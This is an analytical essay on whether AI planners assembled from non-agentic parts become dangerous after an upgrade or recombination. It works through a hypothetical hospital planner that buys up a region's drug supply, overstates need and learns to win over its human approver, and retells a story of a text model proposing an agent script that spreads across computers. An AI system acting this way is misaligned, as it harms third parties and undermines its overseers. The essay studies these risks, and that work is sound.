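# Can a planner built from safe, non-agentic parts become dangerous when its parts are upgraded or recombined?

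## The parts of a planning system and the question about them

A planning system is a computer program that predicts the results of several courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted result. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. Older systems relied on equations that engineers wrote, while newer ones learn to predict from data. Many now also use a large language model (LLM) for part of the work. An LLM is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a given passage.

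Different teams can usually build and test the parts of a planning system separately, and the parts need not pursue any goal. For example, a program that predicts drug deliveries gives the same prediction whether or not anyone acts on it. Modular planners appeal to people who worry about AI systems with goals of their own, because a planner made of harmless parts might be harmless too. It is unclear whether harmless parts do make a harmless planner, or whether the planner would stay harmless after someone upgrades a part or connects the parts differently.

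### The parts and the loop

The *world model* predicts what will happen if the system takes certain actions. The *proposer* suggests candidate plans. The *scorer* rates each predicted outcome against an objective that people have stated in advance. The *search* generates candidates, gets a prediction and a score for each, and keeps the best. The *scaffold* is the ordinary code around these parts. It calls them in sequence, stores their results and passes the chosen action to the outside world, for instance by filling in an order form on a supplier's website.

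Together they run a loop:

1. **Propose.** Given the present state s₀, the proposer produces candidate plans, each a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, a_T.
2. **Predict.** For each plan the world model computes the states that would follow, one from the last: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
3. **Score.** The scorer turns each predicted sequence of states into one number, often a sum over the time steps.
4. **Keep the best.** The search retains the plan with the best score. If it has compute left, it returns to step 1 for more candidates.
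5. **Act.** The scaffold carries out the first action of that plan, or the first few.
6. **Observe.** The scaffold records what happened and updates the present state.
7. **Repeat** from step 1.

Only step 5 acts directly on the world. Steps 1 to 4 produce text and numbers, which a person could read without acting on them. The system makes a new plan after each action, so a wrong prediction on Monday need not ruin the plan for the whole week.

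### A planner for one hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a planner to keep one scarce drug in stock. The planner's only objective is the share of days on which the pharmacy has any of the drug. If xₜ is the stock on day t and N is the number of days, the score is (1/N) · Σ 1[xₜ > 0], where 1[xₜ > 0] is 1 on a day with stock and 0 on a day without.

The world model has learned from several years of regional records, which show who ordered what, how long deliveries took, and how the wholesaler divided its stock in a shortage. Each hospital's share was proportional to the need it stated. The scaffold can send orders, state a need and pay from the hospital's account. The only check is a cap on the size of any single order.

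In the weak version the proposer is a short program that varies two numbers, the stock level at which to reorder and the quantity. It copies the stated need from the pharmacy's own records. The best plan it ever produces is to reorder earlier. The hospital then replaces this program with an LLM. The new proposer still suggests earlier reordering, but its candidates also include overstating the hospital's need when the wholesaler starts to ration, and buying up the region's supply at the first sign of a shortage, in several orders that each stay under the cap. With invented figures, the predictions for one year might look like this:

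| Candidate plan | Which proposer suggests it | Predicted days in stock, of 365 | Predicted days without the drug, summed over other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder at one week's stock | both | 332 | 40 |
| Reorder at two weeks' stock | both | 350 | 44 |
| Overstate need during rationing | LLM only | 359 | 130 |
| Buy up the regional supply | LLM only | 364 | 410 |

The search keeps the plan with the highest number in the third column. That plan is earlier reordering when the weak proposer suggests the options, and the buy-up when the LLM does.

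Only the proposer changed between the two versions. The world model, scorer, search, scaffold and cap stayed the same. The old system's world model would have given the same forecast for the buy-up if anyone had given it that plan. It also forecasts the harm in the last column, but the scorer does not use that column. The LLM produced a list of options, some of them bad, which is roughly what a planning consultant does in a brainstorm.

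The example is simplified, since a buyer at a real pharmacy would probably notice an enormous invoice, but it makes every step from the swap to the harm visible.

### Systems built this way

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described a much more ambitious design of the same general shape in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world. The actor proposes sequences of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow and fills in what perception has missed. The cost module gives each state a single number, the "energy", which represents the system's discomfort and which the actor tries to minimize. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. In the vocabulary above, the cost module is the scorer, the actor combines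 proposer and search, and the configurator and memory do some of the scaffold's work.

LeCun's cost has two terms, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The intrinsic cost IC is hard-wired, and for a robot it might rise when the battery runs low or a limb takes too much force. The trainable cost TC, or critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, which lets the system avoid some long simulations. Both terms are weighted sums of smaller ones, and the configurator sets the weights so that the system can focus on one subgoal at a time. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may alter the intrinsic cost itself, because behaviour might otherwise drift in a bad direction.

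His planning procedure, "Mode-2", is close to the seven steps above and differs mainly in how the search can improve a plan. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost. It can then adjust a plan step by step to lower that cost, instead of trying candidates one at a time. LeCun allows for tree search and similar methods where this works badly. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture notes on the proposal, Dawid and LeCun (2023) compare Mode-2 to model-predictive control with a learned world model, and point out that the system can estimate the cost of an action without performing it.

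Mode-2 is slow, so LeCun would train a reactive policy, a network that maps states straight to actions, to imitate the plans that Mode-2 finds. The system could then act in "Mode-1" without running the loop. A tester who examined the route from perception to action in this mode would find no separate scorer on it, even though the scorer had shaped everything the policy does.

LeCun presents the whole system as an architecture for autonomous agents, so he does not claim that modularity prevents agency. The design was also incomplete when he published it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed training the critic and the configurator among the open problems. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun had left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in its seed round, according to Financial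 Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

Planners built around LLMs have a similar structure but were developed differently. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as text predictors that developers first optimise for prediction and then retrofit for control by adding tools and orchestration code. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this added code scaffolding, which it defines as any method of structuring the calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals, including extra prompts, memory, tools and planning mechanisms. Its example is AutoGPT, a program that takes a high-level goal from the user and repeatedly has a language model produce some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. The paper does not count the underlying models of its time as agents, but says scaffolding can make such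 a model more agentic.

Some of these systems follow the loop almost line by line. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), one LLM call proposes actions, a second simulates the outcome of each, and a third estimates how much reward would follow later. The value of an action a in situation o is

Q(o, a) = r′ − λ + γV̂(o′),

where r′ is the simulated immediate reward, λ a fixed penalty for each step, o′ the simulated next situation, V̂ the estimate of later reward and γ a factor that discounts it. The program executes the action with the highest Q. None of the three calls makes that choice, which comes from a comparison of numbers in ordinary code.

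Other designs give the LLM a smaller role. In *SCOUT* (2026), a robot planner for scenes where some objects hide others, the LLM names the objects worth moving and a rough direction. A world model and a tree search determine what is feasible and choose the plan, and a few fallback actions cover useful moves the LLM omits. In *GATS* (2026), the LLM is part of the world model. The planner looks up an action's effects first in a formal specification, then in statistics from past runs. If both fail, it queries the LLM and stores the answer for reuse. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a family of systems in which one mechanism proposes behaviour, a world model predicts the consequences and a score ranks the candidates.

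A part here means a role, and the same LLM can fill one role or several. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, one LLM serves as the proposer, the world model and part of the scorer, so a developer who replaces it with a newer model upgrades all of these at once.

### Upgrades and recombinations

A modular planner can change in two ways while keeping its stated objective. An *upgrade* replaces one part with a stronger one, or gives the search more compute, while the rest stays the same. The hospital's new proposer was an upgrade, and having the search compare a hundred thousand plans instead of a hundred would be another. A *recombination* connects existing parts in a new arrangement, or adds a loop, a memory or a tool.

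As an example of recombination, suppose the hospital's planner began as an advisory tool. Every Monday it printed the five best ordering plans, and a pharmacist chose one or sometimes rejected all five. When the pharmacy got busy, somebody wrote a short script that submits the top plan automatically and feeds the delivery records back in. No part got better at its job, but the system now performs steps 5 to 7 of the loop, which the pharmacist used to do, and nobody rejects all five plans anymore.

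Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, recognize this danger in their own proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities but has no goals. They concede that a user could turn it into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers through external scaffolding and feeding in the new observations. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that non-agentic planners might not threaten anyone directly but would increase the planning ability available to agents once someone builds them.

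Changes to a planner's memory can change its world model's predictions without any retraining. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the policy and the world model are both frozen. After each action, the system stores what happened in memory, and when a prediction turns out wrong, another LLM adds revised rules. The world model's later predictions depend on that memory.

The distinction matters for testing. An upgrade introduces a new part, which a careful developer will test. After a recombination, every part is identical to one that has already passed its tests, so repeating those tests in the same conditions would give the same results. Real changes often combine the two, as when a developer adds a new LLM and a new tool for it to call. LeCun's configurator blurs the distinction further because it re-weights the cost terms from task to task as part of normal operation.

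### The argument

The worry about such planners comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. The parts of a planner can each be non-agentic: none of them selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world.
2. A system assembled from such parts can nevertheless act as an agent.
3. Upgrading one part can raise the system's steering power, which is, roughly, how improbable an outcome it can reliably bring about.
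4. An objective and checks that were adequate for the weaker system can fail for the stronger one if they stay as they were.
5. Safety proofs about the separate parts do not rule this out.

Therefore a planner whose parts have all passed inspection can become dangerous when one part changes. Recombining the parts can also make it dangerous, by premise 2, because a new loop or tool may turn them into something that acts.

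Premises 1 and 2 have support from people who otherwise disagree about what to build. Eric Drexler, a researcher who favours dividing AI work among many bounded systems, describes a system in which generative models produce diverse plans, critics help select among them, and separate agents with budgets and schedules carry them out. He observes that most of the plans would be discarded, which fits the idea that proposing a plan is different from pursuing it. The essay *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* also holds that the features of an agent can sit in separate components with scaffolding between them. But it is unclear how much the argument depends on premise 2, since other hospitals run out of the drug whether or not anyone calls the planner an agent.

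The hospital case depends largely on Premise 4. The cap on single orders was a reasonable check on a proposer that could only vary dates and quantities, and the stock-days objective did no harm while the best available plan was to reorder earlier. Making the objective immutable, as LeCun proposes, would not have helped, because the objective was never changed. It was incomplete from the start, but the weak proposer never produced a plan that exposed the gap. A defender of modular design can answer that people should review the objective and the checks at every upgrade. This is sensible advice, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that testing the parts is enough.

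Premise 5 says that proofs about a planner's separate parts do not rule out the danger. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) claims a formal result supporting this in one setting, where two components that each work correctly jointly acquire a forbidden capability. But a proof about the parts and their connections together might still rule the danger out. If the planner's builders could state in advance everything its parts might do to one another, and prove from this that the whole is safe, the danger would be gone, even though the separate proofs would not have ruled it out.

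## Whether a planner made of non-agentic parts is itself an agent

The first two premises of the argument depend on what counts as an agent. Researchers define the word in several ways, and four of their definitions are exact enough to apply to a planner and to each of its parts. The complete hospital planner is an agent under all four, with one proviso. The definitions differ on whether some of the planner's parts, and much simpler things such as thermostats, are agents.

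### Four definitions

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take to change the world. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system is agentic if it has all three, and each comes in degrees. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome can be intelligent but has no affordances in this sense.

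Whether a program has a preference can depend on how its learning objective was chosen. Suppose a program learns to label images by giving each label the most accurate probability it can. Bengio and colleagues do not count this program as goal-directed, because its learning objective follows from the observations alone. If its developer gives one label twice as much weight as another, the program has a preference, because someone had to choose that weight.

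They claim that removing any one pillar removes agency altogether. In the same discussion, they make the weaker claim that removing one would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a property that comes in degrees is hard to remove completely. Their design, the Scientist AI, constrains two pillars in case one constraint fails.

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and describe it along four axes: how little people have specified the system's behaviour in advance, how goal-directed that behaviour is, how directly it affects the world, and how well the system can achieve goals over long periods. They call any system with a relatively high degree of agency an agent, but set no threshold. Intelligence is not a separate axis, and a system that only helps people make decisions ranks low, however good its advice.

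*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test instead. A system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour to a change in how its actions affect the world. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, ice makes it slip the wrong way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

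In the formal version, every variable is paired with a mechanism that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others change in response. The choice counts as a decision if the rule changes in response to a change in another mechanism, but stops doing so once the experimenter cuts off all the effects of the choice. The second condition rules out things that respond to the world for reasons other than their effects on it.

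The same experiments show that the mouse's position is only a means to getting the cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that it is optimising some utility function U with some level of competence. The other is a random guess. For a system with behaviour π,

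MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ],

where d is a decision, o is what the system observes before making it, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all its decisions. The maximum is over model behaviours π′, each of which achieves some given level of expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible.

A mouse that sees the cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best model of its behaviour predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any utility function U that the system's decisions cannot affect.

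MEG measures evidence of a goal, and pursuing an easy goal leaves little evidence. In a small simulated grid, a policy optimal for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8, and one optimal for reaching a goal region three squares long scored 16.8. The hospital's planner would show the same effect. In a year of plentiful supply, almost any ordering rule keeps the drug on the shelf, so a full shelf is weak evidence of what the planner optimises, though it would be considerably stronger evidence during a shortage.

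### The same cases under each definition

The people who proposed these definitions discuss only a few of the cases below, such as the thermostat and the chess program. The verdicts on the other cases come from applying the definitions as written.

| System | Three pillars | Four axes | Causal test | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | No, it has no preference | Low | No, if only forecast and weather count | Zero for the weather |
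| Chess engine | Yes, within chess | Fairly low, little direct impact | Yes if it searches using editable rules, no if it is a frozen network | High for winning |
| Thermostat | Barely, almost no intelligence | Low, fully specified | No, unless its designers count as part of it | Maximal for room temperature |
| LLM answering one question | No before tuning, weakly after | Low | Unclear | Uninformative for its own text |
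| Planner's world model | No, it has no preference | Low | No, if accuracy is left out | Zero for the drug when disconnected |
| Planner's proposer (LLM) | As for the LLM above | Low | Unclear | Zero for the drug when disconnected |
| Planner's scorer | No, a preference without affordances | Low | No | Zero for the drug when disconnected |
| Planner's search | No, it has no affordances | Low | Yes for the score, no for the drug | Zero for the drug when disconnected |
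| Planner's scaffold | No, affordances without a preference | Low, despite direct impact | No | About zero if it receives random plans |
| Whole planner | Yes | Fairly high | Yes, if new records reach the world model | High for days in stock |

The definitions disagree most about the thermostat. MEG treats it like the mouse that always finds the cheese. The room is cold or warm, the heater is on or off, and a thermostat that always chooses correctly scores 0.69 for each choice. But if someone modified the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so it fails the causal test. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the modified heater. Similarly, for most trained reinforcement learning systems,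 they consider the training process an agent because it adapts, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

Chess programs differ in whether they need retraining to adapt to a rule change. A program that searches a tree of possible moves has the rules written into it, so it may choose a different move as soon as someone edits them. A network that proposes a move without searching would need retraining. Bengio and colleagues would count both as goal-directed because both prefer winning to losing.

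The weather model is the easiest case under three of the definitions. It would learn a changed climate from new data whether or not its forecasts had any effect, so it does not adapt for the sake of those effects. The causal test gives a different result if the analyst includes the model's training and the accuracy of its forecasts. Kenton and colleagues classify a critic, a component that learns to predict rewards, as an agent whose utility is the accuracy of its own predictions. By that reasoning, a weather model in training is an agent that aims at accuracy, and so is the hospital's world model. Kenton and colleagues accept that such labels depend on which variables the analyst includes.

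MacDermott and colleagues criticise the causal test on related grounds. The same mouse can appear in a causal model with or without separate mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent only in the model that has them. MEG gives the same score either way, but that score still depends on which outcome the analyst chooses to measure. A deterministic system is always maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. If the analyst overlooks the outcome a system is optimising for, the score will be misleadingly low.

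An LLM answering one question is hard to classify because "LLM" can refer to models trained in different ways. Bengio and colleagues regard a model that has only learned the distribution of human text as not goal-directed. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which makes it somewhat goal-directed. One could apply the causal test by telling the model that its reader will do the opposite of whatever it recommends. If its recommendation flips, this may show that it adapts to changes in the effects of its output, at least when the prompt describes them. But the model could also flip its answer because text about contrary readers usually continues that way, and a single answer would not distinguish the two explanations.

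### Which step of the loop makes the difference

On the pillars account, parts that are not agents can make an agent, because the planner has all three pillars even though no single part does. The scorer has a preference, because somebody decided that it should count days in stock but not other hospitals' shortages. The scaffold has affordances, since it can place orders and pay for them. The world model has most of the knowledge.

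In step 5 of the loop, the scaffold carries out the chosen action. This step adds the affordances, since without it the planner can only print output. It also moves the planner up Chan and colleagues' axis of direct impact. Repeating the loop lets the system pursue its objective for a year instead of an afternoon. Replacing the old proposer with an LLM moves the planner up another axis, because nobody has specified the kinds of plan that the LLM may suggest.

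Step 5 would matter much less without step 4, in which the search keeps the best-scoring plan. If the scaffold instead carried out a candidate drawn at random, it would still send orders to the wholesaler, and some would do harm. But the aim of keeping the drug in stock would no longer explain which orders it sent, and MEG for days in stock would fall to about zero.

We can use the invented figures from the hospital example to calculate MEG before and after the hospital upgrades its proposer. The possible decisions are the four plans, and U is the predicted days in stock. The planner with the LLM always chooses the buy-up, which is the unique best of the four, so it scores the maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The old planner always chooses to reorder at two weeks' stock, which is only third best. The hypothesis that it is maximising days in stock predicts this choice hardly better than a random guess,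 so the old planner scores about 0.005. The scorer and the search are the same in both planners. If the analyst counts only the two plans that the old proposer could suggest, the old planner scores 0.69. An evaluator who counted all four would report that the old planner had almost no goal and the new one a strong goal, even though the objective had not changed.

A part's own MEG score can also change when it is connected to other parts. The world model scores zero for keeping the drug in stock while nothing uses its predictions. Inside the planner, its predictions influence orders, and accurate predictions generally lead to more days in stock. Assuming that the world model is optimising the stock therefore makes its behaviour somewhat easier to predict, even though its predictions haven't changed. This is a good reason to treat MEG as evidence about goals, as MacDermott and colleagues do.

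The most important step for the causal test is step 6, in which the scaffold records what happened. Suppose the wholesaler starts halving the share of any hospital that overstates its need. Step 6 currently updates only the record of the present state. The planner would register the lower stock, make a new plan using the same outdated prediction, and perhaps overstate the need again, much as the thermostat keeps switching on the modified heater. If the new records are also used to retrain the world model, or are stored in a memory that it consults, the predicted benefit of overstating falls and the search no longer selects that plan.

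Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, the planner with the learning world model is an agent, but the planner with the frozen one is not, unless its developers and their retraining count as part of it. This qualifies the agreement about the whole planner. The frozen planner can still harm the other hospitals, because it can buy up the regional supply this week. The test was designed to identify goal-directed influence, and a system can do a lot of damage by acting on predictions it never revises.

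#### The search as a borderline part

Premise 1 holds that each part can be non-agentic, and the search is the hardest part to reconcile with it. Kenton and colleagues analyze actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning in which a critic estimates the reward from each action and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. They classify the actor as an agent, with the critic's estimate as its utility. The hospital's search does the same job as the actor when it picks the plan with the highest score. However, the paper's introduction gives actors and learners as examples of non-agentic components from which an agent emerges.

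One defence of premise 1 is that the search only compares numbers. The same code could sort invoices by date, and the numbers refer to drug deliveries only because the world model and scorer supply them. This defence works while the search is a separate part. If a developer sells all three as a single component, that component selects plans by their predicted consequences, and it is doubtful that it should be called non-agentic. Whether premise 1 is true therefore depends partly on how the builder divides the planner into parts.

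The actor-critic case also shows that an analyst who examines the parts one at a time can miss the system's incentives. The critic aims only at accurate predictions. If its predictions stay fixed, the actor does not respond to a change in how its actions affect the world. Kenton and colleagues describe an apparently reasonable diagram in which only the critic is an agent. An analyst using it would conclude, incorrectly in their view, that the system was not trying to influence its environment or its reward. When they merge actor and critic into one agent, the incentive to control both the environment and the reward appears.

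The second premise therefore has good support, because under each definition, parts that do not aim at the drug supply can be connected into a whole that does.

### A text predictor that proposes an agent

In these examples a developer decides to add the step that acts. The online writer Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story in which a text predictor suggests that step. The developer in the story has been careful. The model is an LLM with better intuition than any human, but it has no wants, and it answers questions well only because training made it good at that. It keeps no memory between runs, and each run amounts to about ten seconds of human thought, so it cannot form long plans. It also has no conception of itself as a particular machine in the real world.

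The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The developer then asks for a better way. This time the model replies with a short script, a list of commands for a computer to carry out:

1. Store a statement of the goal, together with the command that queries the model.
2. Ask the model for ideas, one on each line.
3. For each idea, ask the model in a fresh run for code that implements it.
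4. Run that code, then go on to the next idea.

The script is cruder than the planning loop. It has a proposer and a step that acts, but it doesn't predict or score anything, and it tries every idea instead of choosing the best. Veedrac still calls it an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it.

The developer reads the script, sees that it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and does not run it. Veedrac imagines that, if run, the code might have crashed or caused a nuisance by making many purchases.

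Or one run of the model might detect that it is meant to be part of a coordinated whole and that the coordination is poor. It suggests tasks such as measuring the time left and passing this on to later runs. To carry them out, a sub-program has to rebuild the program that called it, and the new version allows further changes. Programs spread across the local computers. One branch starts to store its sub-programs' results in a database, becomes better organised than the other branches, and shuts them down. All the development takes place in the programs around the model, which is no smarter than at the start.

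The first half of the story is convincing. If a model gives good answers to questions about how to get something, and an agent is a good way to get it, then some of its answers will be agents, even if the model has no hidden motive. Forbidding that answer may not help much. In the story, when the developer rules out scripts that call the model itself, the model suggests using another model.

The second half depends on more assumptions. Somebody has to run the script, which is plausible, since programs such as AutoGPT exist to turn a model's proposals into actions. The model also has to be competent enough to write code that works. The script printed in the essay probably would not work. Veedrac points out that it queries the model under a file name the model invented. It also misspells a variable, probably by accident, so the ideas from the second command would never reach the third.

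Getting from a working script to a self-organising swarm would take many more successes in a row from a model that can think for only ten seconds at a time. Veedrac answers that only one branch has to survive. This is a fair point if the branches fail for different reasons, but having thousands of them does not help if they all fail because of the same weakness in the model.

Training rewarded the model for text that resembled human text, and most people who ask about paperclips are told where to buy them. Veedrac accepts that nothing trained the model to give answers so much better than its examples, and treats the swarm's usefulness for getting paperclips as a coincidence. Whether real predictors would exceed their examples by that much is an empirical question that a story cannot settle.

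Veedrac also concedes that people find it easier to avoid optimising the wrong things when no agent is doing it for them. In the story's actual ending, the developer easily declines to run the script. An intelligent agent that wanted the script to run would have made that harder. This is an advantage of systems without goals, though it protects only people who read and understand the script.

### When a person carries out the plan

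Suppose the hospital's planner is an advisory tool again, but the LLM now proposes the plans and the Monday printout shows only the best one. That plan is the regional buy-up, and a pharmacist places orders by hand. If the pharmacist places these orders, the other hospitals lose as many days of the drug as they would if an automatic system had placed them.

One view is that the danger lies in the person, and that the planner is like a consultant whose bad advice the client is free to ignore. The pharmacist has the authority to order or refuse, and the printed plan has no effect unless someone acts on it. Chan and colleagues give two practical reasons why having a person in the loop matters. An agent working alone can take several consequential actions quickly, before anyone notices. And when a system has to work through its user, the user's expertise limits what it can do. A pharmacist who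 must place each order by hand has several chances to question where all the stock is coming from.

The other view is that the danger lies in the planner and the plan it selects. The printout gives dates and quantities but not the 410 days without the drug at other hospitals, and the pharmacist never sees the candidates that the search rejected. People also rely on automated systems more than they should, as Chan and colleagues note, and a pharmacist who approves everything performs step 5 about as dependably as a script. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that an AI system confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances through its human operators. Under MEG, too, a score of zero is guaranteed only if the system's decisions have no causal path to the outcome, and a pharmacist who acts on the printout provides one.

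In a more extreme case from Veedrac's essay, the developer tells the model that humans will build a paperclip factory themselves and that it should only give advice. The model helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which works very well as a factory and stays entirely under their control. But it would kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong string of bits. This danger arises even though the model only answered questions and the people only followed good advice about making paperclips.

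The two views are partly answers to different questions. A regulator deciding whom to hold responsible would naturally start with the person who signed the orders and whoever decided what the printout should leave out. For a safety engineer trying to prevent the next case, it is more useful to ask which single changes would have prevented this one. With the old proposer, no pharmacist would have received the buy-up plan. Even with the LLM, a pharmacist who knew about the other hospitals would probably have rejected it. Giving pharmacists that information would be easy, because the world model already forecasts the harm and the hospital could add that column to the printout.

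This protection weakens if the world model learns to predict the pharmacist. If past records show which plans she approved, the model can learn that she approves plans with small orders and reassuring descriptions. A plan she rejects adds no days in stock, so these plans score better and the search will favour them, even though nobody has asked the system to persuade her.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposal to make content recommendation safer by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. This was meant to remove the recommender's incentive to shift the user's opinions. But if developers train the user model on past users' clicks, as they commonly do, its predictions reflect how people change when they see the recommended content. A recommender that optimises those predictions will adapt to how people can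 be influenced. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this in the Scientist AI by having it make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. The hospital could take a simpler precaution and leave the pharmacist's past approvals out of the training records.

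## How an upgrade to one part raises steering power

The hospital's new proposer raised the predicted days in stock from 350 to 364. Premise 3 is that such an upgrade can raise a planner's steering power. If we put a number on steering power, we can calculate how much each kind of upgrade adds and when it adds nothing.

### Counting in bits

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a count that needs two ingredients. One is a preference order, which ranks outcomes from worst to best. The other is a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were steering towards the good ones. Steering power is then

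−log₂ P(a baseline outcome scores at least as well as the achieved one).

Each extra bit halves the probability that the baseline matches or beats the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 bit if the baseline matches or beats it half the time, about 10 bits if it does so one time in a thousand, and about 20 bits if it does so one time in a million.

Suppose the hospital simulates 1,000 years in which staff reorder by habit, without a planner, and that 250 of those years have at least 350 days in stock and only one has at least 364 (these figures are invented). The old planner's 350 days then correspond to log₂(1,000/250) = 2 bits of steering power, and the new planner's 364 days correspond to about 10.

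Yudkowsky adds that the same calculation works for plans as well as outcomes, provided that someone can predict what the plans would lead to. This version suits the planner because its search compares plans. But the bits then describe a predicted outcome, and they apply to the actual outcome only if the prediction holds and the scaffold can carry out the plan.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the hospital compared its planner with experienced buyers who reach 364 days in one year out of four, the buy-up would be worth 2 bits instead of 10. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several such measures, argues that finding the right baseline is basically the whole problem, because it requires knowing which outcomes are hard to reach. The choice of baseline matters less when we compare two versions of one planner. The version with the better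 outcome never gets fewer bits, whichever baseline we use, although the size of the gap can change a lot.

The preference order causes a different problem, because it records which outcome is better but not by how much. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and that an AI which found it would be nothing to fear. A commenter gives a case where half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the maximum value. One bit is enough to find one of those, and another hundred bits would add at most 1% of the maximum.

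The count also leaves out how much good or harm an outcome does. The buy-up would score the same 10 bits if it harmed nobody, because the other hospitals' 410 days without the drug do not affect the ranking. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the size of the differences between outcomes by measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst one. This fails because adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push the result arbitrarily close to zero. Bits therefore measure only how strongly a planner steers, and someone still has to check which outcomes it steers towards.

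Critics of Yudkowsky's measure also object that it ignores effort, so an exhaustive search with unlimited time would score highest. The best reply is to score a particular system with a particular computer and deadline. This suits the present question because more compute is one of the upgrades.

### Four upgrades, one at a time

In the calculations below, a "good" plan is one that does very well on the planner's stated objective, so the regional buy-up counts as good.

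#### More compute for the search

Suppose the proposer draws n plans independently from the baseline, and the search keeps the one with the best score. The n plans divide the ranking of all plans into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. Only one gap lies above the best plan, so on average a share 1/(n + 1) of all plans would score higher. Steering power is therefore about log₂(n + 1) bits, or 10 bits for 1,000 plans and 20 bits for a million. Each doubling of compute adds about one bit.

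We can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the selection moves the distribution of chosen plans from the proposer's own distribution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of plans proposed. Converted to bits, the bound is 8.5 for 1,000 plans and 18.5 for a million. These figures differ from those in the first calculation, but in both calculations the thousandfold increase adds about 10 bits.

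Both results assume that the proposer keeps producing new plans. If an LLM's 1,000 suggestions contain only 50 distinct ideas, the search gets about log₂(51) = 5.7 bits from them.

#### A more accurate world model

If the world model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it predicts all t steps of a plan correctly with probability pᵗ. Raising p from 95% to 99% has a modest effect on one step and a large effect on a long plan:

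| Accuracy per step | 20-step plan | 100-step plan | Longest plan with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |

The last column uses the formula ln(0.5)/ln(p), which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives for language models that carry out long tasks. Cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the feasible plan about five times as long.

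Suppose a 20-step plan is worth 10 bits if all its predictions hold and nothing otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages over all the possible outcomes of an action. By that measure, the upgrade raises the plan's value from 3.6 to 8.2 bits, even though the search finds the same plan.

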